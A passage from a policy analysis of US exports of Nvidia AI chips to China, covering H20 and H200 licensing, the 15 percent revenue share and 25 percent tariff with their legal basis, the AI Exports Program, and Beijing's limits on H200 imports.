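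The measure also treats a sale to a rival as a success like any other. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 show how little such a sale adds to the global share. Counting only Nvidia and Huawei, with about 23 million and 0.88 million H100 equivalents of output, Nvidia's share is

23 / 23.88 = 96.3 percent.

Suppose Nvidia makes another 600,000 H200s and sells all of them to China.

| | Without the sale | With the sale |
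|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's share of the two companies' output | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| Nvidia's share of China's new compute | 0% | 41% |

The sale raises the global share by a tenth of a percentage point but increases China's new compute by about two thirds. These figures exclude other chipmakers and smuggled or rented chips, but including them probably wouldn't change the contrast. The case that sales to China matter for the rest of the world depends on Huang's further claim that Chinese developers who work on Nvidia's chips will produce models that favor those chips everywhere.

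Huawei also can't fill the world's data centers soon. If it exported every chip it makes this year, those exports would equal less than 4 percent of the two companies' combined output, and Chinese developers would get no Huawei chips. Sacks and Huang were worried about later years. Huawei mostly competes for customers in China for now, but it could have chips to spare for export by 2030 if Chinese memory production grows as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario.

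### Selling to allies and selling to China

The administration was defending two policies with one argument, and they differ in almost every practical respect.

| | Full stacks for allies and neutral countries | Weaker chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| Official basis | Action Plan and executive order, July 2025 | H20 decision, July 2025, and BIS rule, January 2026 |
| Goods | Hardware, data, models, security and applications | Chips |
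| Who uses the compute | Buyers that accept American security requirements | Chinese companies |
| Effect on Huawei | Keeps it from gaining customers abroad | Competes with it at home |
| Main risk | Chips or computing power reach China | China's compute grows directly |

Officials often treated selling a chip and selling the complete American package as the same thing. Lutnick was defending sales of the H20, which is only a chip, when he spoke of addiction to the American technology stack. A large Chinese internet company that buys the H20 runs its own models and applications on it, so the United States supplies the hardware and CUDA while China keeps the layers that Huang himself considers most important. A Gulf government that bought the complete package would depend on American companies for much more.

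In the Action Plan, the White House set opposite goals for allies and adversaries. It wanted to export the full AI stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and warned that these countries would otherwise turn to America's rivals. A page later, it described denying "our foreign adversaries access to this resource", meaning advanced compute, as a matter of national security.

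The plan called for chip features that verify a chip's location, and for more monitoring in countries where buyers might divert chips to China. It proposed new controls on the parts of chipmaking machines, since existing controls covered mainly complete systems. It also proposed pressing allies to adopt American controls by threatening tariffs if they sold China what the United States would not. The White House published these denial measures about a week after Nvidia announced the return of H20 sales. Eight days after the plan came out, Beijing raised its concern that H20s could be tracked.

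One could reconcile the plan with the sales by arguing that the H20 doesn't count as an advanced chip. That argument is fairly strong for training but weak for inference, and it fails completely for the H200, whose sale the administration approved in December 2025.

### The opponents

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the idea that a rival's AI is good for America because it runs on American chips. Patel told Huang that Amodei had compared this to Boeing boasting that it made the missile casings for nuclear weapons sold to North Korea. Huang called the comparison "lunacy" and said that China can make chips itself.

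The comparison to warheads is overdrawn, since people use most AI chips for ordinary purposes. But it does show a real weakness in market share as a goal, because the nationality of a chip's maker doesn't affect what its owner does with it. Anthropic has its own interests here, since it competes with Chinese developers for customers and has to buy chips that are in short supply. Huang made a similar complaint when he said that giving up China would be "all for the benefit of one company".

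Other opponents had worked on the problem in government. Chris McGuire, whose forecasts of Huawei's output appear above, served on President Biden's National Security Council. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, joined other former officials and experts in July 2025 in urging the Commerce Department to reverse the H20 decision. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, also criticized the decision. These opponents objected to sales to China. Their position is compatible with wanting American companies to sell as much as possible to India or Brazil, which is roughly what the Action Plan proposed.

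By late 2026 there were also signs of disagreement inside the administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for a rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies, described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually credit their own regulations to others, and the wording suggests that BIS, whose head had defended the H200 sales, wanted people to know where the rule came from. The release also repeats the commitment to spreading American technology around the world.

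### What the export program has delivered

The executive order set up a program in which groups of companies propose complete AI packages and the Commerce Department selects some of them. The Export-Import Bank, the State Department and other agencies then help arrange deals that meet American security requirements, as IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* explains.

The program started slowly. The International Trade Administration (2026), the Commerce agency that runs it, accepted proposals only from April to June and announced in July 2026, almost a year after the order, that it had received 78 applications. On November 16 the Commerce Department selected 33 packages. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). The program is now called the American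 SI Exports Program because another executive order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Sixteen months after the order, the program had produced a list of approved sellers, but their selection doesn't mean that anyone has bought a package. American commercial diplomats will offer the 33 packages to foreign governments and companies from what officials call a "menu" (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). If a customer chooses one, the sellers get faster export reviews, priority in talks between governments and priority referrals for federal financing.

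Even future sales may not show that the AI Exports Program works. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that it could become a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If companies sign ten contracts and would have signed eight without help, the program has added two. Salesforce's package, for example, combines the company's existing cloud service, data tools and AI agents, and Salesforce already supports government work in more than 30 countries, according to Stan. A new contract in one of those countries would be weak evidence that the program had won business from Huawei.

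The largest announced chip deals have come from negotiations between governments. In November 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Nvidia's sales to China were far smaller, at $2.4 billion in the last quarter before it stopped shipping there. The Qatar deal resembles the Gulf deals of May 2025, which the administration made before the export program existed.

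On November 30 the program was due to open a second phase, in which companies can apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack. This should make sales easier to arrange, but it weakens the original idea, because a country that buys only American chips can run Chinese models on them.

The government has meanwhile made some of the intended markets harder to reach. Under the rule that formally ended the Diffusion Rule, BIS now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud provider can therefore build a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian company that wants its own chips has to apply. Technopolis News says Nvidia may lose customers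 in the four Asian countries. BIS has also said it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion, so the governments that Washington wants in its AI alliance now have to consider that risk when they choose a supplier.

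## The H20 reversals and the government's share of sales

Between April and August 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China, agreed to allow them again, and then asked for 15 percent of the proceeds. Nvidia sold very few H20s on these terms and paid the government nothing. For the stronger H200, the administration replaced the share with a 25 percent tariff, which has a firmer legal basis and has probably brought in several hundred million dollars. Both charges work against the dependence strategy by making American chips more expensive for Chinese buyers, and they don't change what the buyers can do with the chips.

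### The ban of April 2025

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the H20 to China. Five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The stated reason was the risk that the chips would be used in or diverted to a Chinese supercomputer, as Mobile World Live reported from Nvidia's stock market filing.

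American export rules define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second in a limited space. About 4,550 H20s reach that threshold, according to a letter that Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) later sent to the Commerce Department. Chinese buyers already had nearly 1.5 million H20s, enough for about 330 such machines. The ban therefore came too late to keep China from having a supercomputer, though it could still limit how much computing power China added.

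Nvidia first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20s in stock, orders it had placed with suppliers and related reserves. NVIDIA (2025) reported a final charge of $4.5 billion in its results for the quarter that ended on April 27. The company sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in that quarter. It would have sold about $7.1 billion without the ban, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), so it also lost about $2.5 billion in sales.

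The charge was large because Nvidia had designed the H20 for China. Richard Windsor, an analyst quoted by Mobile World Live, put the H20's computing throughput at 14 percent of the high-end chip's and so doubted that Nvidia could sell it elsewhere. He was mostly right, because although Nvidia sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China in the following quarter, according to AlphaStreet, this was small compared with its earlier sales to Chinese companies.

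### The release and the 15 percent

On July 14, Nvidia announced that it was applying to resume H20 sales and that American officials had assured it of licenses, Wccftech reported. Maginative's *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue* recounts that Lutnick defended the decision by citing the rare earth magnet deal and calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip.

Neither explanation addressed the reason for the ban. If using the H20 in a supercomputer posed a risk in April, it still did in July, and magnets do not reduce that risk. The chip's rank among Nvidia's products matters less than how it compares with what Chinese companies could otherwise buy. The H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese firms were mass-producing, especially in memory, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China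 Review* (2025).

Like Pottinger and the other former officials who wrote to the Commerce Department, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, objected. He told The Wire China (2025) that controls on AI chips should not be up for negotiation. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected to how the administration had made the decision. In a July letter, they wrote that they no longer trusted it to follow the evidence-based process involving several agencies that Congress laid down in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the chip controls.

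The government began issuing licenses in July. Huang met President Trump on August 6, and five days later Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. The arrangement covered Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. According to Fortune (2025), Trump said he had wanted 20 percent but Huang had bargained him down. He also called the H20 "obsolete". No American company had ever agreed to pay part of its revenue for export licenses, according to a newspaper report cited in Reason's *U.S. Revenue Grab on Chip Exports Raises Legal, Economic Alarms* (2025).

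Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that the announcement surprised officials at BIS. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2025), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal a "beta test" and asked why the government should not expand it to other industries.

### What Nvidia shipped and paid

The sums involved looked large in August. Fifteen percent of the $7.1 billion of H20s that Nvidia could have sold in the quarter of the ban would have been about $1.1 billion. Later that month, the company said it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in October if geopolitical problems eased.

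NVIDIA actually sold about $50 million worth of H20s. Large orders never came because of those problems and stronger competition in China, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's November 2025 earnings call. By then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the chip. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results* lists $57 billion in revenue for the quarter, and the H20 brought in less than a thousandth of that.

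Nvidia did not pay the government $7.5 million, its 15 percent share of $50 million in sales. In August 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, pointed out that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment (Fortune, 2025). *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, told congressional investigators under oath in December 2026 that Nvidia had paid no share on the few chips it shipped. He said it had refused because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". Teter was speaking only for Nvidia, so his testimony does not show whether AMD paid anything.

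### Whether the government could charge a share

Under Article I of the Constitution, Congress may not tax "Articles exported from any State". Southern delegates to the convention of 1787 wanted this protection because their states depended on crop exports, which they feared a northern majority would tax. The clause does not restrict bans, so the government could forbid H20 exports altogether, but that does not mean it could allow them in exchange for a percentage of sales.

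Two Supreme Court decisions show how strictly the justices have read the clause. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), IBM had paid a federal tax on premiums for foreign insurance, including policies on goods being exported. The government argued that the tax was general and didn't single out exports, but the Court held that taxing insurance on goods in export transit was still unconstitutional.

*United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998) is closer to the chip deal. It concerned a harbor charge of 0.125 percent of a cargo's value, which the government defended as a fee for the use of ports. The justices unanimously rejected that defense for exports, because the value of a cargo is a poor guide to how much the shipper uses a harbor. A share of chip revenue has the same defect, since reviewing a license for $1 billion worth of chips doesn't cost a hundred times as much as reviewing one for $10 million.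 Tom's Hardware notes that the government already charges fees under its arms export rules, and that these are fixed regardless of the value of the goods.

The second objection is that the Export Control Reform Act prohibits BIS from charging fees in connection with "the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application (quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank). Teter gave both the statute and the Constitution as Nvidia's reasons for not paying.

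The best defense against the constitutional objection is that TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia can ship them to China without their entering the United States. American export controls still apply, because a rule extends them to foreign goods made with American technology. But Cato concedes that such chips are not "exported from any State", which weakens the constitutional claim. This defense doesn't answer the statutory objection, because the ban on license fees applies wherever the chips are made.

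Defenders could also argue that the payment was a voluntary contract, not a tax, but that is hard to accept when the alternative was to sell nothing in China. Courts are generally wary when a government offers a benefit only to those who give up a constitutional protection. Nvidia also didn't pay when asked, which contradicts this defense. Huang did promise to obey a law requiring payment, but that is different from agreeing to a private bargain. He told the House investigators that he would pay if the government enacted the rule through proper procedures and applied it to the whole industry, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026).

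The government might answer the statutory objection by arguing that a share of later sales isn't a fee for considering an application. The statute's wording leaves some room for this. But Trump described the payment as what he received in exchange for the licenses, so a court would have good reason to connect the two.

No court has ruled on any of these points. IBM and U.S. Shoe reached the Supreme Court because they had paid and wanted refunds. Nvidia had nothing to recover, and a company whose sales depend on licenses has little reason to sue the government that issues them. When the deal was made, the White House said it was still working out its legality and mechanics, and it never published a rule that anyone could challenge.

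### From a share to a tariff

When Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, the government's share had risen to 25 percent. Huang told House investigators that Trump opened at 50 percent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump settled on 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Teter recalled Trump asking what charges of 5, 10, 15 or 25 percent would do to Nvidia's business. Teter heard that the H200 charge was imposed because more money should go to the Treasury (Bardella, 2026, *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Just Handed Congress a Roadmap*).

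The government collects the 25 percent as a tax on imports, which requires an odd journey:

1. TSMC makes the H200s in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia ships them to the United States and owes the 25 percent tariff when they enter.
3. An independent laboratory tests them.
4. Nvidia exports them to an approved Chinese customer under a BIS license.

Trump imposed the tariff on January 14, 2026, the day after BIS released its rule on H200 licenses. The tariff applies to covered chips intended for customers outside the United States, as Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains. An H200 for an American data center is therefore exempt.

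Nvidia's legal objections may have led to this arrangement. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, attended Teter's interview. He said the administration devised the tariff after Teter warned that a direct payment had no legal basis, according to *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026). Meeks is a critic of the sales, but the order of events fits his account.

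A tariff is legally safer than a share of sales. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, and Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 gives the president power over imports that threaten national security. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted that a president could use this power to charge fees on imported oil. Since customs officials collect the tariff at the border, the government can also say that BIS charges nothing for the license. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* expected the tariff to face less legal scrutiny than the share for roughly this reason.

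Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, think the tariff is an unconstitutional export tax in disguise. In a November letter released by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they argued that Congress wrote Section 232 to protect the country from dangerous imports and Trump had used it to do the opposite. They asked the Commerce Department to preserve its records for an investigation.

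There is a strong argument that the chip tariff is in substance a tax on exports. American customs law normally refunds most of the duty on goods that an importer sends abroad again, a practice called drawback. The chip tariff does the opposite, since importers pay it only on chips that leave the country. Any threat to national security from an H200 bound for China also comes from exporting the chip, not importing it.

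Because the detour takes the chips through an American laboratory, the government also can't rely on the best defense of its earlier 15 percent share, which was that chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China never leave an American state. If a court treated the tariff as a tax on exports, the constitutional claim against it would be stronger than the claim against the 15 percent share.

Still, the tariff would probably survive a court challenge. Judges usually defer to presidents on national security, and the detour has a purpose apart from the tariff, because the laboratory test lets officials check that the chips match the license. The test doesn't explain the 25 percent tariff, but the government would have to explain it only if someone sued, and the most obvious plaintiff is again Nvidia.

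### What the tariff has brought in

The tariff raised almost nothing at first because Nvidia had exported so few H200s to China by July 2026. In August, Nvidia forecast $108 billion in total revenue for the next quarter, still assuming none from data center chips in China.

Its licensed sales to China in that quarter came to $2.4 billion after all. If customs officials applied the tariff to the full sale price, the government received

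0.25 × $2.4 billion = $600 million,

which is about as much as Nvidia takes in every half-day. The true amount could be lower, because the value that an importer declares at the border may be less than what the final customer pays. New receipts have presumably stopped along with Nvidia's shipments.

The government has not published a total. Taylor (2026), in *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal*, estimates that the government may have received nearly $1 billion and complains that nobody in the administration has said where the money went. Miles Taylor is a former Homeland Security official and a prominent opponent of Trump, but his complaint is fair.

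The chips in Hong Kong add to the uncertainty. If all 600,000 were part of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, their average price would be $4,000, far below that of an H200. Either Nvidia has not yet counted most of them as sold, or the reported number is too high. The tariff is due when a chip enters the United States, not when it reaches its buyer. If the stored chips went through an American laboratory, the Treasury may therefore have collected several times $600 million, even though Beijing is keeping the chips out.

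### What a charge does to the sales

Either Nvidia or its customers must bear the cost of a charge. The example below applies both charges to the final price of an invented chip that costs $5,000 to make and sells for $10,000.

| | Buyer pays | Government gets | Nvidia's profit | Profit as a share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 | 50% |
| 15%, Nvidia absorbs it | $10,000 | $1,500 | $3,500 | 35% |
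| 15%, Nvidia passes it on | $11,765 | $1,765 | $5,000 | 42.5% |
| 25%, Nvidia absorbs it | $10,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | 25% |
| 25%, Nvidia passes it on | $13,333 | $3,333 | $5,000 | 37.5% |

To keep its profit on each chip, Nvidia has to raise the price by more than the rate of the charge, because the charge also applies to the increase. In the example, a 15 percent charge lowers the profit margin by 7.5 to 15 percentage points. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein estimated a similar range of 5 to 15 points for the real chips, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia, AMD To Hand Over 15% Of China AI Chip Revenue*.

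A 25 percent tariff, if passed on to buyers, helps Huawei by making Nvidia's chips a third more expensive while Huawei's Ascend chips cost the same. The Tax Policy Center, a research group, warned in 2025 that the government's share would give China another reason to look for other suppliers or make its own chips. It also expected more smuggling, because smugglers do not pay the charge.

Both effects are probably modest while chips are scarce. Chinese buyers who already pay triple last year's price for an H200 server are unlikely to stop buying because of a tariff, and a legal chip with the tariff may still be cheaper than a smuggled one. The tariff would hurt Nvidia more once Huawei could supply most of the chips Chinese companies want.

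The charge also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. The Commerce Department had licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese companies by November 2026. Assuming a price of $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $14.5 billion, and the tariff on them would raise about $3.6 billion. If officials found a reason to revoke the licenses, the government would have to give up that money.

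However, the federal government collects about $5 trillion a year, so $3.6 billion is less than a thousandth of its revenue. That seems too little to decide policy by itself. The greater danger may be political. A president who personally negotiated a payment can present it as a success and would find it awkward to conclude later that the sales were a mistake. The government's financial interest could also grow. In December 2026 Trump told the New York Post that he had thought about having the government take a stake in Nvidia, Cameron reports. The government would then gain from Nvidia's sales worldwide while deciding which to allow.

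The 25 percent charge is hard to defend as a price for the security risk, like the taxes economists often recommend on pollution and other activities that harm others. The rate of such a tax would have to reflect the harm. It would be higher for a more powerful chip or a buyer with military ties, and sales too dangerous to allow would be banned rather than taxed. Trump and Huang instead reached 25 percent by bargaining, and the same rate applies to every approved buyer. Paying the tariff also doesn't reduce an H200's performance. When lawmakers asked Huang about selling Blackwell chips to China, he said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted 25 percent of those sales too.

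## H200 licenses and Beijing's refusal to buy

The dependence strategy requires Chinese companies to buy American chips, but since the summer of 2025 the Chinese government has kept them from buying most of the chips that Washington was willing to sell. In the first half of 2026 the Commerce Department licensed more than 850,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips for Chinese companies. By November only tens of thousands of H200s had reached mainland China, about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia had stopped shipping. If Beijing has permanently rejected American chips, the strategy's first premise is false. The evidence fits rationing better than outright rejection, but rationing gives the United States little of the dependence it wanted.

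### Beijing's resistance to the H20

Soon after Washington reopened H20 sales in July 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia over concerns about remote tracking, and three Chinese agencies then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter of the April ban to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. Some buyers may have been waiting for a better chip, but Huawei could hardly have replaced so many chips within two quarters, so government pressure probably explains most of the fall.

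These agencies seem to have relied more on advice than on a formal ban. A Chinese internet company needs its regulators' goodwill for much more than chips, so it has good reason to treat their advice as an instruction. Informal pressure also suits a government that may change its mind, since the government can let in as many chips as it likes without repealing anything.

### The terms of the January 2026 rule

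President Trump announced the H200 decision on his Truth Social network on December 8, 2025, after weeks of deliberation with advisers. He said that shipments would go only to "approved customers" and that China's president, Xi Jinping, had responded favorably, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect with its January rule, which attaches these conditions to case-by-case review:

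| Condition | What the exporter has to show |
|---|---|
| Performance | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, with an explanation of any change in specifications since launch |
| American supply | No delay to American orders for any of its advanced chips, and no diversion of factory capacity from American buyers |
| Volume | Exports to China and Macau of no more than half the amount shipped to American users |
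| Testing | Confirmation of the specifications by an independent American laboratory before export |
| End use | No military, intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use |
| Customer checks | The buyer's screening procedures and physical security, and a list of remote users in China, Russia and six other places |

The volume limit is cumulative, not annual. The exporter adds up the TPP of all the H200s it has shipped to American users since the chip went on sale, and it may ship up to half that amount to China and Macau. To export 600,000 H200s, Nvidia must have shipped 1.2 million to American users. The limit rises only when Americans buy more H200s, and they are moving to newer generations, so it will soon be close to a fixed lifetime total. A nearly fixed total protects American buyers, but it gives a Chinese company little reason to plan its next five years around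 the chip.

The laboratory needs to test only a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips perform as the license application describes. The customer checks, not the laboratory test, cover who will use the chips. Under those checks, a Chinese cloud company must name the customers in China that will use the chips remotely, and Nvidia passes the list to BIS.

The cloud company and its customers also may not transfer the weights (trained parameters) of a model trained on the chips to anyone the license doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would bar a developer from publicly releasing the weights of a model it trained on a Chinese cloud company's H200s. BIS may not intend that result, but a developer that publishes its models would have to consider the risk.

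Beijing probably doesn't like these terms. An American agency would learn which Chinese companies use which data centers and gain some say over the release of Chinese models. Nvidia also offers optional software that can verify a chip's location, as Tom's Hardware notes. Beijing had summoned Nvidia over this kind of tracking less than six months before the rule came out.

The buyers also objected to the security conditions. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told congressional investigators that he and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had shared drafts of the conditions with Chinese companies. The companies proposed changes and asked that two more server makers be allowed to take part, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026). The two Republican chairmen object that Nvidia was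 helping companies such as Alibaba negotiate the conditions. The discussions may have a more innocent explanation, since an exporter can't certify a customer's security procedures without discussing them with the customer. Either way, the conditions were an obstacle to sales separate from any objection in Beijing to American chips as such.

### From licenses to deliveries

On February 24, 2026, David Peters, the assistant secretary of commerce for export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported a week later that American officials were considering a limit of 75,000 chips for each Chinese company, with AMD's MI325 chips counting toward it. By May the Commerce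 Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms, but none had received any chips. In July a unit of ZTE, which Washington had briefly cut off in 2018, was among the latest to win approval, AsiaOne reported.

The licensing figures became public on November 19, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the records (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). They cover 21 license applications up to May 11, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The table shows these figures alongside what reporters later learned about deliveries.

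| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell, by May 11 | More than 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs |
| BIS approved, by May 11 | 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, early November | About 600,000 H200s |
| Delivered to mainland companies, by early November | About 10,000 H200s each for several companies |

The requests alone come to nearly four times Huawei's output for 2026, measured in H100 equivalents. Sellers have a reason to ask for more than they expect to get, but the gap is so wide that Chinese companies probably wanted many more H200s than either government was willing to allow.

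BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Alibaba's allowance equals the limit officials discussed in March. Tencent's is twice that, perhaps because BIS counted a subsidiary separately.

All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Chris McGuire called it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the AI chips sent to China had gone to such companies. His percentage is correct for approvals but does not measure shipments, because the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The January rule uses its own legal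 definition of the military end users it excludes, so being on the Pentagon's list did not automatically disqualify a buyer.

H200s began to reach the mainland in noticeable numbers in the summer. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the Financial Times, reports that the two companies had each received roughly 10,000 by mid-August. For Tencent, that was about 7 percent of what BIS had approved. Beijing was now the bottleneck, since its state planning agency had to approve each purchase. Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep most of the chips the US had approved off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run so many.

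The instruction is in effect to store the chips, since their destination can't power them. That makes some sense for an undecided government, because trucks could bring the chips across the border within days of an approval. By early November, Beijing still had not allowed bulk imports, though small quantities had come in through intermediaries and indirect routes, AsiaOne reported.

Nvidia then stopped shipping. Colette Kress announced the halt on November 17 and said the company's forecast included no further licensed sales of these chips. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne. Three days later a spokesperson said shipments had stopped despite the existing approvals. By early December there was no sign that they had restarted.

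The halt should not be counted as another Chinese refusal, because it came within days of Huang's resignation, when any sale to China was a political risk for Nvidia. However, Nvidia also had little reason to send more chips while hundreds of thousands remained unsold near China. The American government does not appear to have ordered the halt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", Broadband Breakfast reported.

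### Checking the stockpile against Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 25 is far too little to cover the whole stockpile. To see how many chips it could cover, one needs a price, and Nvidia doesn't publish one. The unofficial mainland market gives a rough upper limit. Before prices there tripled, an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000, or $37,500 per chip with a share of the server included. At that price,

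$2.4 billion / $37,500 = 64,000 chips.

At $25,000 per chip, the price assumed earlier to value the licenses, the result is 96,000 chips. Nvidia had therefore probably recorded sales of 60,000 to 100,000 H200s. If five companies had received 10,000 each, at most about 50,000 of the reported 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be among those sales.

The most likely explanation is that Nvidia still owns most of the stock, since a company records revenue when it hands goods over to a customer, not when it moves them to a warehouse. The Financial Times report from August supports this, as it said Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. The timing also fits. In mid-July, Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Almost the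 whole stockpile must then have arrived in less than four months, which is plausible only if most of the chips already existed.

The reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong slightly exceed the known total of nearly 580,000 licensed, even before the chips on the mainland are added. This gives some reason to doubt the figure, because Hong Kong counts as part of China under American export rules and chips stored there need licenses. The licensed total may leave out licenses issued after May, but the Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people and is close to the most that could legally be there. The evidence for a stock of several hundred thousand is good, and 600,000 is best treated as a high estimate.

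Who owns the chips matters for the dependence strategy, because Chinese companies that had paid for them would have a strong interest in pressing Beijing to let the chips in. If Nvidia owns them, it bears most of the cost of the delay. At $25,000 each, 500,000 unsold chips represent $12.5 billion in sales that Nvidia hasn't made, and the chips lose value the longer they go unsold.

### Haste and delay at BIS

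The US government caused some of the delay. BIS lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, and Kessler insisted on reviewing nearly every application himself, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*. Nvidia said in November that review and licensing had taken more than six months.

In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed staff in the preceding months to approve H200 sales faster. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over the objections of other government departments, according to the summary in Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026).

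The two accounts are compatible, since an official who personally handles nearly every application can delay most of them and still push a few through. The Commerce Department has defended its approach by citing the extra security requirements in the January rule, but that does not answer the accusation that Kessler overrode other departments. The rule replaced a presumption of denial with the judgment of several agencies, so if Kessler overrode them, the review was weaker than the rule suggests.

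American reluctance can't explain most of the missing deliveries after the summer, which is the main point for the dependence strategy. BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell, but mainland companies received only a small fraction of the approved chips.

### Three explanations for the refusal

By mid-January 2026, David Sacks, who had defended chip sales as the president's AI adviser, was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing American strategy (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). If he was right, the dependence strategy has a basic flaw, because it assumes that developers choose their chips and that the difficulty of leaving CUDA will keep them on Nvidia. A government that wants independence can make the choice for them and accept the difficulty. James argued in August that the H200 had come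 too late because Chinese chips were already taking over the market.

A more hopeful view for Nvidia is that Beijing is rationing American chips or bargaining over them. It may want enough H200s to train good models, but not so many that Huawei loses its customers. Or it may be holding out for better chips, probably Blackwells. Defenders of the sales can then argue that Beijing will gradually loosen its restrictions as companies short of computing power press officials for more approvals.

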